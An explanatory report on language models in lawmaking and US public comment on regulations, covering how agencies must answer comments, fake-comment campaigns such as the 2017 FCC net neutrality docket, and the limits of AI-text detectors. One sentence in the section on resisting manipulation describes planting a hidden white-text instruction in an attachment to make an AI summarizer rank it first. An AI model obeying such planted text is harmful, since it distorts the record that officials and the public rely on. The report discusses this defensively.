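# AI in Legislative Drafting and Public Comment on Regulations

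## How does public input become law, and where do language models enter?

Most democracies make binding rules in two stages. A legislature passes a statute, which gives a ministry or agency the power to write detailed regulations. The public can try to influence both stages, by lobbying legislators over a bill and, in many countries, by commenting on a draft regulation before it takes effect. Nearly all of this work is reading and writing, and people on every side now use language models for some of it.

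A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, so it can write, classify or summarise text on request. It can also produce fluent text that is false. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, published in ChatGPT's first months, explained that this happens because the model works by prediction and is not an encyclopedia.

### Notice and comment

US federal agencies make regulations through a procedure called notice and comment, which Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency may regulate only where a statute gives it authority, and it begins by drafting a proposal. At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a working group with members from all the relevant offices writes the draft, according to Gehrke and Paz's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (2024). A White House office reviews the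 draft if it has large economic effects or raises important policy issues. The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with its reasons and usually the full text of the planned regulation. The proposal, the comments and the final rule go into a public file called the docket.

Anyone may then submit "written data, views, or arguments" under section 553 of the Act, reproduced on the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page. The comment period usually lasts 30 to 60 days, though it can run to 180 days or more for a complicated rule, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). When it closes, the agency must consider the comments and publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose with the final text. In that statement, the agency describes the facts it relies on, replies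 to the major criticisms and explains why it did not choose the alternatives. Persuasive new data may lead it to change or drop the rule.

Nothing in the Administrative Procedure Act exactly requires agencies to reply to comments, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review*, and for most of its history the duty has rested on lower-court decisions. For decades judges treated a missing reply as evidence that a rule was unreasonable. In 2015 the Supreme Court described the reply as a procedural step that the Act itself imposes, a shift that Levin discusses in a Yale Law Journal essay. The duty covers only significant comments, meaning those that could change the rule if they were right. An agency therefore need not reply to a letter that says only "I oppose this," but it must reply to one showing that it misread its own data.

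People and firms harmed by a final rule can challenge it in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action*, judges may ask whether the agency had the authority to act, whether it followed the required procedure, and whether its choices were reasonable and adequately explained. The leading test for that last question comes from a 1983 case known as *State Farm*. As Pierce (2026) describes it in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, the agency must look at the relevant data and offer a "satisfactory explanation" that connects the facts it found to the choice it made. The explanation must rest on the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had before it when it decided. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court put an air-pollution plan on hold because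 the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned response to a concern that commenters had raised.

Agencies have reason to worry about this. Phillips and Moffa (2026) report that about 45% of a subset of challenged EPA rules from 1972 to 2022 failed in court. They cite an earlier study of 93 appellate cases that found a 31% failure rate for EPA decisions. Both figures cover only decisions that someone challenged in court, so the failure rate for all rules must be much lower.

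An agency may skip the procedure for "good cause", for instance in an emergency or to make a minor correction. Courts read that exception narrowly, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes, but the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) cites criticism that the administration has misused it to speed up deregulation.

### Arguments and head counts

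In notice and comment, a public comment matters legally if it contains an argument or a fact that the agency has to deal with, and a single letter can be enough. According to the Office of the Federal Register's guide, an agency may not base its final rule on the number of comments for and against. That number would also be a poor measure of public opinion, because the people who comment are not a representative sample.

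In practice the principle is less clear-cut. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), advice to agencies from a federal body that studies procedure, takes no position on what weight, if any, the number of comments should carry. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026), Marcum and Paine, former officials who had to answer comments themselves, stress that agencies have no duty to consider volume, but grant that a high count attracts press attention and roughly indicates support or opposition. The counts are also rising. On Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site, agencies published about 279,000 comments on rules a year between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. A few dockets with very large responses account for much of that.

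A bill takes a different path. In Congress, a member decides what the bill should do, and the member's staff turn that into instructions. Lawyers in the nonpartisan Office of the Legislative Counsel then write the statutory language. Lobbyists often supply draft language too. A committee may hold hearings and amend the text before the full chamber votes. No statute obliges a member to answer letters or explain a vote, and a member may properly vote no because ten thousand letters from the home district oppose the bill.

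The same is largely true of city councils, school boards and many regional regulators, whether their members are elected or appointed. Some of these boards must also give reasons when they make rules, but their members still decide by voting, and the volume of messages they receive can sway them. Large numbers of fake messages are therefore the more direct threat to legislatures and boards, while agencies are more vulnerable to fabricated evidence or to overlooking a good argument.

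### Do comments change rules?

The largest body of evidence comes from *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), for which a team mostly at Stanford collected 42.3 million comments to 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026, together with 22,400 final rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received 30.6 million of those comments, but the team has so far matched only one FCC docket to rules, as a test. So the findings rest on comments from Regulations.gov, about 8.3 million of which had usable text.

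The researchers first grouped near-identical comments so that a mass comment campaign, in which many people send the same or similar letters, counted once. Such a campaign may be genuine. The largest one here, on the Interior Department's 2017 review of national monuments, ran to about 98,000 copies. Language models then did nearly all the labelling. They split the rules into provisions, each a single obligation, permission, prohibition, condition or exception, and split the comments into separate claims. Search software proposed links between claims, provisions and agency replies, and a language model judged the likely ones.

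To measure influence, the team sampled 1,000 pairs of a comment and a final-rule provision on the same matter. After the comment period, the agency had modified the provision in 800 pairs and added it in the other 200. The model found wording taken directly from the comment in 10.8% of the pairs with a modified provision and 26% of those with an added one. In a further 11.8% and 32%, respectively, the agency had addressed the comment's point in its own words.

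In one case, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed restricting a block of airspace. A commenter argued that a temporary restriction would be enough because the area would be active for fewer than 36 days a year. The agency kept the restricted area but capped its use at 36 days a year.

In that case, the commenter may well have taken the figure of 36 days from the agency's own plans, and shared wording does not show who influenced whom. The percentages cover only comments that already matched a provision the agency had changed, so they are much higher than the chance that any given comment will alter a rule. An annotator who could not see the model's answers reviewed 70 cases and confirmed 80% of those the model had marked as direct borrowing. The annotator also found borrowed wording in most of the cases the model had marked otherwise, which suggests that the model's labels did not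 overstate borrowing.

When agencies answered a comment, they agreed with it 25% of the time, agreed in part 11% and disagreed 35%. In the 558 dockets that Spangher and colleagues studied most closely, agencies answered 54% of the comment groups that addressed a specific provision, but only 6.5% of all comments. The law requires replies only to significant comments, so the low figure does not necessarily mean that agencies neglected comments.

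The finding that about 30% of comments bring specialised knowledge is shakier. A language model labelled 5,987 comments, and a simple statistical classifier extended its judgments to the millions of others. The 30% figure conflicts with the team's own counts, in which individuals filed about 7.7 million comments and nearly one in ten of those was technical. Even if every comment from companies, unions, law firms and advocacy groups were technical, the total would be only about a sixth of all comments. The broader hand check was also lenient, since the single annotator who judged 97 of 104 labels correct could see the model's answers. A stronger test used the FCC's 2017 net neutrality docket, where the agency had cited individual comments in its replies, and the matching software recovered 88% of some 1,200 known links. The evidence that agencies read and use comments is decent, but the exact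 rates are less reliable.

### Four places for a language model

Language models can be used at four steps in the process that turns public input into law: drafting the bill, writing a comment, reading the comments, and drafting the rule. A hypothetical case shows how a mistake at each step would carry through the process.

Suppose a legislator wants safer drinking water on small dairy farms and asks for a bill that lets the agriculture department decide how often farmers must test their wells. A language model drafts the bill, but its text obliges the department to require a test every month, and the bill becomes law without anyone noticing the mistake. Even if farmers object in public comments, the department can't choose a different interval unless another statute allows it.

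Suppose instead that the bill is drafted correctly, and the department itself proposes monthly tests. A farmer in the north knows, though the department does not, that her wellheads are under ice from December to February and nobody can draw a sample. She asks a chatbot to write a comment opposing the rule. It produces two polished pages on compliance costs that cite a nonexistent study and don't mention the ice. The department receives an argument it already had and a false citation to track down.

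Suppose her letter does mention the ice. The department uses a model to sort its 4,000 letters, and the model files hers under "cost". Staff answer the cost objections carefully. The final rule keeps the monthly test, and every northern dairy violates the rule in January. If one of them sues, the judge will find that the department never replied to a significant comment about the ice.

Or a staff member reads the letter, agrees, and has a model write an exemption. The agency's explanation mentions frozen wells, but the regulation exempts any well that is "inaccessible", so a farm with a padlocked pump house can stop testing all year. The comment period is over, so the public can't comment on the error. Errors like this are behind the worry, reported in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026), that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain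 and defend.

### What an intermediary has to do well

Opponents can check a bill or a rule line by line because its text is public. A mistake in a docket summary can go unnoticed, because the farmer may never see the summary and the official who relies on it may never read her letter. Whatever produces the summary therefore has to meet four requirements.

Faithfulness means that a summary reports only what the comments contain and attributes it to the right people. A summary could meet this standard and still be incomplete, because *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) counts a sentence as factually consistent even when it omits details from the source. Faithfulness is also hard to measure for arguments, because a summary may report each statement correctly but misrepresent which claim answers which. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation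 of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) therefore proposes comparing the argument's structure in the debate with its structure in the summary.

Catching the missing ice requires representativeness, which means that the summary keeps the range of arguments people made, including the rare ones. This matters because no group in Spangher and colleagues' data raised the full set of concerns. Economics was the main focus of 63% of industry comments, and legal questions were the main focus of 67% of law firms' comments, while labour unions wrote most often about safety. A summary in strict proportion to volume would suit a legislator who wants to know how constituents feel, but it would serve an agency badly, since the agency may have to answer the one letter about ice.

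A neutral system treats a view the same regardless of who holds it. The point about frozen wells should get the same weight on a trade association's letterhead as in a farmer's misspelled email, and a model that helps people write comments should help supporters and opponents of the rule equally well. Neutrality does not require treating evidence and unsupported assertion alike. Spangher and colleagues also built DOCKETBench to test whose positions models tend to echo.

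A system resists manipulation if nobody can change its output by faking volume or identity, or by planting text meant for the machine. Someone might file thousands of comments under other people's names without their involvement, or make a paid campaign look like spontaneous opinion, which is known as astroturfing. Someone might also hide an instruction in an attachment, in white text on a white page, to rank that submission first. A filter that discards every letter that reads as machine-written would stop some fakes, but it would also discard a letter from a farmer who used a chatbot to write down what she knows. Brookings points out that under the Administrative Procedure Act, the commenter has to be a person, no matter who or what drafted the text.

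## Have manufactured comments changed government decisions?

Showing that a fake campaign changed a decision requires evidence that the comments were fake and that officials would have decided differently without them. Investigators have shown that enormous numbers of comments were fake. It is much harder to show that they changed a decision, because officials in the best-known cases were also hearing from real opponents, lobbyists or lawyers, or had picked a side before the comments arrived.

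### The 2017 net neutrality docket

The largest known set of manufactured comments was produced without a language model. In 2017 the FCC was deciding whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The agency received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

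There were fake comments both for and against repealing net neutrality, according to *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press story (Arbel 2021). A $4.2 million campaign by Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast, produced more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal and sent half a million fake letters to Congress. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality. James's office could not trace another 1.6 million comments on that side, many of which gave addresses outside the United States. If those were also fake, as the total implies, the fake comments against repeal slightly outnumbered those for it.

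The broadband campaign was supposed to collect real signatures. It hired lead generators, companies that gather people's contact details and sell them to marketers. About 80% of the comments were to come from co-registration, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*. People signing up for a reward, such as discounted children's films or a free trial of a "male enhancement" product, would see an invitation to join the campaign against net neutrality beside the offer. The rest of the comments were to come from online advertisements.

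Nearly every lead generator failed to ask people for their consent. Common Dreams (2021) quoted the attorney general's finding that these firms "simply fabricated consumers' responses". They used names and addresses they already had and claimed those people had agreed, and one firm copied details that hackers had stolen and posted online. One of the supposed commenters, a man from Nassau County, New York, had been dead for seven years.

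James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew directly about the fraud, so it did not conclude that they had broken New York law. But it criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. Three lead generators agreed to pay a combined $4.4 million in 2021, and three more companies agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023, as The Independent reported. The first three had also worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns. Those campaigns produced over a million comments to the EPA and other federal agencies, and nobody has published a count of how many were genuine.

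The FCC did repeal the rules, but the fake comments probably did little to persuade its chairman, Ajit Pai. According to the campaign's own documents, the aim was to give him "volume and intellectual cover". One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote that Pai could then "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position", which assumes that Pai had already taken a position.

According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, the 2017 scheme came to light because hundreds of thousands of the comments were almost the same. A language model removes that clue by wording each comment differently. In a talk titled *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, University of Oklahoma researcher Jensen estimated that producing 10,000 unique comments takes a couple of minutes.

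### Southern California's gas-appliance rules

The case people now cite most often as AI astroturfing comes from the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have charged manufacturers a fee for each gas furnace or water heater they sold. The rules would also have set targets for electric models, rising from 30% of sales in 2027 to 90% by 2036. District staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths by reducing nitrogen oxides, which form smog.

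Before the vote, an agency that usually gets a handful of comments on an agenda item received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. The Los Angeles Times obtained public records showing that the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that markets an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology reprinted the story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid.

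That does not prove the emails were fake. Many advocacy groups use software that fills in a letter for supporters to send at the press of a button. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database, or about 25 people for every email sent. Klink said in a statement that the campaign had informed residents about the rules' high cost and made it easy for them to write to the board.

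There were still reasons for suspicion. The district told Planning Magazine (*Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*) that its staff had flagged the emails after examining their language patterns and metadata. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, described an email that thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several messages under different names came from a single CiviClick address, though that might be normal for a platform that sends mail for its users.

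Staff then contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it.

Those three denials are serious, since each points to an email sent in the name of someone who had not agreed to it. They reveal very little about the other 20,000. With three denials in five answers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of falsely attributed emails runs from roughly 23% to 88%, or from about 4,600 emails to 17,600. (That is the Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples. A more cautious formula gives 15% to 95%.)

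Even this range is too narrow, because it assumes that the five people who replied were a random sample of all the senders. The other 167 of the 172 never answered, and those who did may well be unusual. Someone who learns that a stranger has used their name has a strong reason to write back, but nobody can reply from a made-up address, and a person who pressed a button months earlier may have forgotten doing so. The false share among the 172 could be anywhere from under 2%, if everyone who stayed silent had really sent the email, to about 99%, if none of them had. The district said that it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

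It is also unsettled whether a language model wrote any of the emails. The Los Angeles Times reported that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, despite the headline on the reprint. Clevinger has since told both the newspaper and Takemura that CiviClick did not use its AI tools in this campaign, though he confirmed that the company offers them to clients for personalising messages. A campaigner for the Sierra Club, an environmental group that backed the rules, told Takemura he was highly skeptical of that denial. The group's press release, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), refers to "more than 20,000 AI-generated comments" as fact, but the district has not concluded that AI wrote them. For the three people who denied sending anything, the question hardly matters, because an email sent in someone else's name misleads a board whether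 a person or AI wrote it.

Unnamed agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails "almost certainly" influenced the vote. Klink went further in a sponsored trade magazine article, saying the platform had "made the ultimate difference". But he was promoting a successful campaign to other consultants, and neither he nor the insiders cast a vote.

The board was also under heavy pressure from other sources. In the weeks before the vote, the federal prosecutor for the region, a Trump appointee, warned that his office would go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. In 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost. According to *Southern California Air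 Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*, a statement from Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported the rules, industry opponents had got the proposal substantially weakened months earlier.

One member switching sides would have produced a tie, so the emails may have changed the result. The prosecutor's threat and the mayors' letters could also have changed it, and the public evidence isn't enough to determine whether the emails did.

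An investigator with the power to demand CiviClick's records could find out how many of the senders had agreed. Environmental groups asked California's attorney general to investigate. According to the Sierra Club, 22 state and local officials made the same request to him and to four district attorneys in March 2026. Takemura reported in mid-March that nobody had yet opened a formal investigation.

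### Three smaller campaigns

The officials' letter also covered a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area. The air district there had adopted a rule in 2023 to phase out gas water heaters. The rule would have applied from January 2027 whenever an owner replaced an old heater. Emails opposing the district's rules came through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. Speak4's client was the Bay Area Council, a business association whose members include Chevron.

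Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reported at least 85 emails that concerned locals had not written or sent. According to Takemura, the San Francisco Chronicle found only ten people who said they had never sent the comments under their names, so most of the 85 are unverified. Green also found that Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Chronicle had published its findings by mid-March, before that quarter began, so the payment is poor evidence of who financed those emails. A council spokesman did not answer Green's questions about what the money was for.

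In the spring of 2026, the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year, and the council's side claimed victory. On November 4, the board voted 16 to 1 for the delay and added exemptions that could spare up to half of the owners who replace a heater, according to CalMatters' *New deadline for phaseout of gas water heaters gives Bay Area homeowners* (2026). In the Bay Area Air District's official announcement, *Air District Board of Directors adopts water heater rule amendments* (2026), the board's chair said that members had raised questions about cost and installation in May and that the amendments addressed them.

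The emails had complained about cost as well, so the campaign got much of what it asked for. But the denials had been public for more than seven months before the vote, and the vote was lopsided. The 85 emails, some already discredited, are unlikely to have produced that result.

In Forsyth County, North Carolina, a campaign of this kind seems to have hurt its own cause. In 2025, county commissioners received hundreds of nearly identical emails supporting the energy company Williams's plan for 24 miles of gas pipeline. Soraghan (2025) reported that one came from an address beginning with "sexdemon". Two commissioners wrote back to the supposed senders, who said they had not sent the emails. One of the two, Dan Besse, said that if Williams had hoped to build goodwill, the effort had backfired.

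Carolina Political Review's *A fossil fuel company attempted to fake a grassroots movement* (2025) traced this campaign to CiviClick too. The student magazine recorded two accounts of how people had consented. In one, each sender used a web page and could check the draft before it went out. In the other, a Williams employee told the commissioners that people had opted in simply by supporting energy infrastructure and reliable energy, and he would not confirm that each had approved the message sent in their name. When a company treats someone's support for a cause as permission to write for them, the result falls between an outright forgery and a signed letter. Some of the disputed emails in California could be of this type.

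In 2026 Ohio's Power Siting Board refused a permit for Crossroads Solar, a 94-megawatt solar farm, even though reporters had found dozens of opposing comments with apparently false names or false claims to live in the county. Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* reports that the board acknowledged the problem but held that there was substantial opposition regardless. The developer disputed that. It removed the duplicate, anonymous and unverifiable comments and found that nearly half of the remaining comments from nearby towns supported the project.

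The decision depended mainly on local governments. One township had been neutral until a trustee changed his mind and its board voted 2 to 1 against the project. The siting board's staff then reversed their earlier recommendation to approve it. The trustee said the staff report had changed his mind and did not mention the comments.

### Experiments on legislators and the public

Cases like these can't isolate the effect of a fake message, because nobody can rerun the vote without it. A field experiment by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested a narrower question, whether legislators can tell machine-written mail from human-written mail. In 2020 they sent about 35,000 emails on six policy issues to more than 7,000 state legislators. People had written half of the emails, and GPT-3, then the leading language model, had written the rest. Kreps and Kriner reasoned that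 legislators would not spend time answering messages they recognised as machine-written, so a lower reply rate to the GPT-3 emails would show that they had noticed.

On three issues, legislators replied to machine-written and human-written emails at statistically indistinguishable rates, according to the Brennan Center. On the other three, they answered the machine-written emails less often, but only by about 2 percent on average. GPT-3, which wrote those emails, was a weak writer by current standards. For example, it had trouble keeping its argument consistent in an email taking the conservative side on gun control. Newer models make few such mistakes, so any gap is probably smaller now.

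The experiment shows that a fake constituent can get a reply from a legislator's office, but it did not measure whether anyone changed position afterwards. An office may answer nearly everything with a standard letter, so a reply does not show that the message influenced a vote.

Jensen interviewed staff at six federal agencies about "opinion spam," his term for mass, computer-generated or fake comments. One view was that "comments are not votes," and staff mostly ignore the spam because it repeats itself or lacks substance. The law allows this, but the interviews indicated that volume can matter because political appointees and elected officials want to know how many comments came in. Staff also complained that spam takes time to process and may crowd out other people's input. The agencies disagreed about how big the problem is.

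Jensen and his colleagues also tested how fake comments affect other people. They built a copy of Regulations.gov and recruited about 1,300 US citizens, none of whom took part as officials. In the first experiment, participants read about an invented gun regulation and could comment on it, and some saw opinion spam among the existing comments. People who were already engaged with the issue commented anyway and became more confrontational. The far larger group who were merely aware of the issue were discouraged by the duplicate comments. If that holds outside the laboratory, a fake campaign could change a docket by driving real people away, even if the agency discards every fake comment.

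The other three experiments varied whether an AI system, an agency employee, or both supposedly evaluated the comments. With the gun regulation, participants trusted the agency most, and felt most strongly that the public had some say, when an employee worked with AI. With invented rules on immigration and transgender rights, they trusted the agency most when it used employees alone. Jensen's slides give only the direction of these results, not effect sizes, so it is hard to know how much the differences would matter in a real rulemaking.

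### A counter that anyone could inflate

Appointees and reporters have usually taken their comment counts from Regulations.gov. Until September 2026, anyone could raise the site's count without writing fake comments, as *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) explains. When a commenter attached a file, the form asked whether it contained comments from more than one person, as it might if an organisation submitted its members' letters together. A commenter who ticked yes could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the docket's total without checking it.

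Marcum and Haddad tried it on a Bureau of Land Management docket, and the comment count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

The flaw had probably already distorted news coverage of a 2026 White House budget office proposal to change the rules for federal grants. Reporters cited 500,000 comments as a sign of public interest. The site showed 496,606 received, but the agency had posted only 164,654, which Marcum and Haddad treat as close to the true figure. Some of the gap could come from genuine letters bundled into one file, which the form allowed, but about 332,000 of the reported comments had no separate public entry in the docket.

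To see whether others had exploited the flaw, Marcum and Haddad drew a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed since January 2025. For most, the number of comments received was close to the number posted. But a Federal Aviation Administration maintenance order for a single Airbus model, the kind of document that normally attracts a few comments from engineers and airlines, showed 656,575 received and 4 posted. A Copyright Office rule about paying royalties online showed 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that somebody inflated these totals, but they could not think of another explanation.

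A large gap between comments received and comments posted can also have a harmless cause. The EPA often posts one representative letter in place of thousands of identical ones. Its 2026 proposal on which waters federal law protects showed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. The agency had labelled 47 of the posted records as mass comment campaigns, which probably account for much of the difference. The flaw does not affect the rising yearly totals that Marcum and Paine reported, because they count only published comments.

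The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on September 4, 2026, about two months after Marcum and Haddad first described the problem. A week later it relabelled the counter to make clear that the total includes unpublished submissions. It did not correct the old totals, and in late October the page for the grants rule still showed 496,606.

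## How many comments are written by AI, and can anyone tell?

Nobody knows what share of all public comments to the US government are written by AI. The published checks each cover one or two sets of comments, and their results range from about 1% to 30%. The best detection software rarely mistakes a long human text for AI writing. It is less reliable on short comments, and it can't reliably distinguish a letter that a model wrote from one that a model edited.

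### Four meanings of "AI comment"

News stories and official documents often treat four different things as one, though each can occur without the others. If the dairy farmer with the frozen wellheads describes the ice herself and has a chatbot fix her grammar, her comment is AI-assisted. If she types "write a comment against monthly testing" and sends whatever the chatbot writes, her comment is AI-generated, even though a real farmer chose to send it.

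A comment is mass-produced if an organiser supplies text for many people to send, as with the 98,000 matching letters about national monuments. It is falsely attributed if the person named on it neither wrote nor authorised it, as with the dead man in the net neutrality docket. Both examples are from 2017, and neither needed a language model.

A letter's wording can suggest that a model wrote it, and comparing letters can reveal a campaign. But to find out whether the person named on a letter agreed to it, an investigator usually has to ask them, as the Southern California air district tried to do with 172 people.

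The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024) defined computer-generated comments as those that a tool had produced "in part or in full". That definition groups a farmer who uses a tool to correct their grammar with a program that files thousands of letters. The document did acknowledge that AI might help people who are new to the process.

Matching text is also becoming a weaker sign of a campaign. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule*, sorted about 51,000 comments on the White House budget office's grants proposal. They found 210 form-letter campaigns, accounting for 16% of the comments, and concluded that opponents had mostly written their own. But their software grouped only near-identical letters. Two scientific societies had set up platforms to help people write to the budget office, so some of the other 84%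 may also have come from organised campaigns. Brookings warned that agencies rely on the same kind of grouping to get through large dockets, and that it will be less useful when the comments all differ.

### The 2019 Medicaid experiment

*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, by Max Weiss, was the first demonstration that a language model could fill a federal docket, and it used a model far weaker than any current chatbot. In October 2019, Weiss tested whether the federal comment site would accept machine-written text in bulk and whether readers could identify it. The comments responded to Idaho's request to attach work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

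Weiss started with the smallest version of GPT-2, a model OpenAI had released that year. He trained it further on 18,896 comments about similar requests from 17 states, after replacing the names of places and governors with Idaho's. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant.

A program filed the comments over about four days, with random pauses between them. After 897 submissions, the site stopped responding to Weiss's laptop's internet address, so the program switched to addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and filed the rest. The machine-written comments made up 1,001 of the 1,810 the site received, or 55.3%. Many made arguments like the ones that had persuaded courts to block work requirements elsewhere. Some were written as if by invented people, such as a "social worker for over 35 years". Weiss had tagged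 each of his comments so that officials could find them, and he withdrew them all.

He then showed a sample to people recruited online. Of 198 recruits, 108 qualified by sorting at least five of six easy examples correctly. Each then judged 20 comments drawn from a pool of 50 machine-written and 50 other comments. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing.

Weiss had discarded about half of the GPT-2 output he read, which made the remaining comments harder to identify as AI-written than unfiltered output would have been. The comments were also under 500 characters, which left little room for telltale mistakes, and the judges were paid online workers with no experience of reading dockets. Comments from a current model would not need to be selected by hand.

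Readers have had practice since then, though. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at a US public policy school to judge up to 100 application essays each. Given one AI-written and one human essay, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70% of the time, which is well above chance but far too unreliable to justify accusing anyone. The essays were at least 250 words long, longer than many comments, and the researchers scored the officers against labels from GPTZero, a commercial detector.

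### What the current checks found

The most careful recent count found very little AI. For the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, researchers ran all 144 comments from two FCC proceedings opened in 2025 through Pangram, another commercial detector. One proceeding dealt with the switch from old telephone networks to internet technology, and the other with satellite licensing. Pangram classed 131 of the comments, or 91%, as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The other 11 contained some text that it scored as AI. (Anthropic's model Claude wrote the institute's post, from prompts by its president, Scott Wallsten.)

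Pangram splits a long document into overlapping passages, called windows, and scores each one separately. It flagged 45 of 972 windows (4.6%) in the telephone proceeding and 11 of 919 (1.2%) in the satellite proceeding.

The window scores can show where in a document someone may have used a model. A filing by the satellite company Embratel had 17 windows. The first seven, which covered the company's background and its main arguments about licensing, scored 4% or less. Seven of the remaining ten scored above 50%, and the highest, at 79%, was a numbered list of proposals. The institute thinks lawyers wrote the core and used AI for the routine parts. That fits the scores, but they would look much the same if Pangram gave high scores to formulaic prose whoever wrote it, and only Embratel's lawyers could settle the question.

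These results are weak evidence about mass campaigns, because companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations filed most of the 144 comments. These groups sign their own names, many have lawyers to write for them, and they gain nothing by filing the same point a thousand times. Someone who wants to simulate public anger will choose a docket where ordinary people are commenting.

The highest published figure comes from comments the Education Department invited in 2025 on planned changes to student aid. Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, ran its own product on them and reported the result as *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes*. The tool marked 215 of 707 comments, or 30.4%, as likely AI. The company had left out another 417 comments because they were shorter than 100 words. The flagged comments are 19% of the full 1,124, and nobody knows how many of the short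 ones AI wrote.

Originality.ai also argued that AI comments clustered on the most important policy questions, because 84% of the flagged comments mentioned eligibility. It gave no such figure for the unflagged comments. The flagged comments were longer, averaging 250 words against 185, so they had more chances to contain any given keyword.

Originality.ai has an interest in reporting a high number, and an outside comparison of seven detectors gives some reason to be cautious about its figure. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the company's tool caught the most AI text but also wrongly flagged the most human text. Pangram ranked first overall.

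*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a much larger study, covered 687,241 complaints about banks and lenders that consumers sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency. It estimated that models had helped write about 18% of the text by late 2024. The method estimates a share for the whole collection without determining who wrote each complaint. The people who file these complaints resemble commenters in a mass docket more than the FCC's telecoms lawyers do, although complaints are not comments on rules. Together with the student-aid figure, this estimate makes it likely that models already help write a substantial minority of what individuals send to agencies.

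The share of comments that are merely AI-assisted could be far larger. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimated that by the end of 2025 almost 90% of papers in a large biomedical archive showed signs of writing or editing by a model. Those signs don't mean that AI did the research itself.

### How detectors work

The simplest detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model calculates the probability of each word given the words before it. If the probabilities for *n* words are p₁ to pₙ, the text's perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) raised to the power −1/*n*. A text in which every word had a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Models tend to produce likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity, and these detectors flag any text that scores below a threshold.

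But people write predictable sentences too. "I am writing to express my strong opposition to the proposed rule" would score as predictable no matter who wrote it. Some newer methods correct for this. A detector called Binoculars, for example, compares a text's perplexity with how surprising one model's predictions are to a second model, to account for subjects where almost any text looks predictable. Pangram takes a third approach, training a model on many examples of human and AI writing to tell them apart.

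Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) found in *Style as a Confound* that AI detectors differ widely in how often they mistake human writing for AI writing. They ran 13 publicly available detectors, with their standard settings, on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT existed, so every flag was a mistake. The four simplest detectors flagged nearly all of the manuscripts. Binoculars flagged almost none, and three detectors trained on examples flagged 17%, 88% and 93%.

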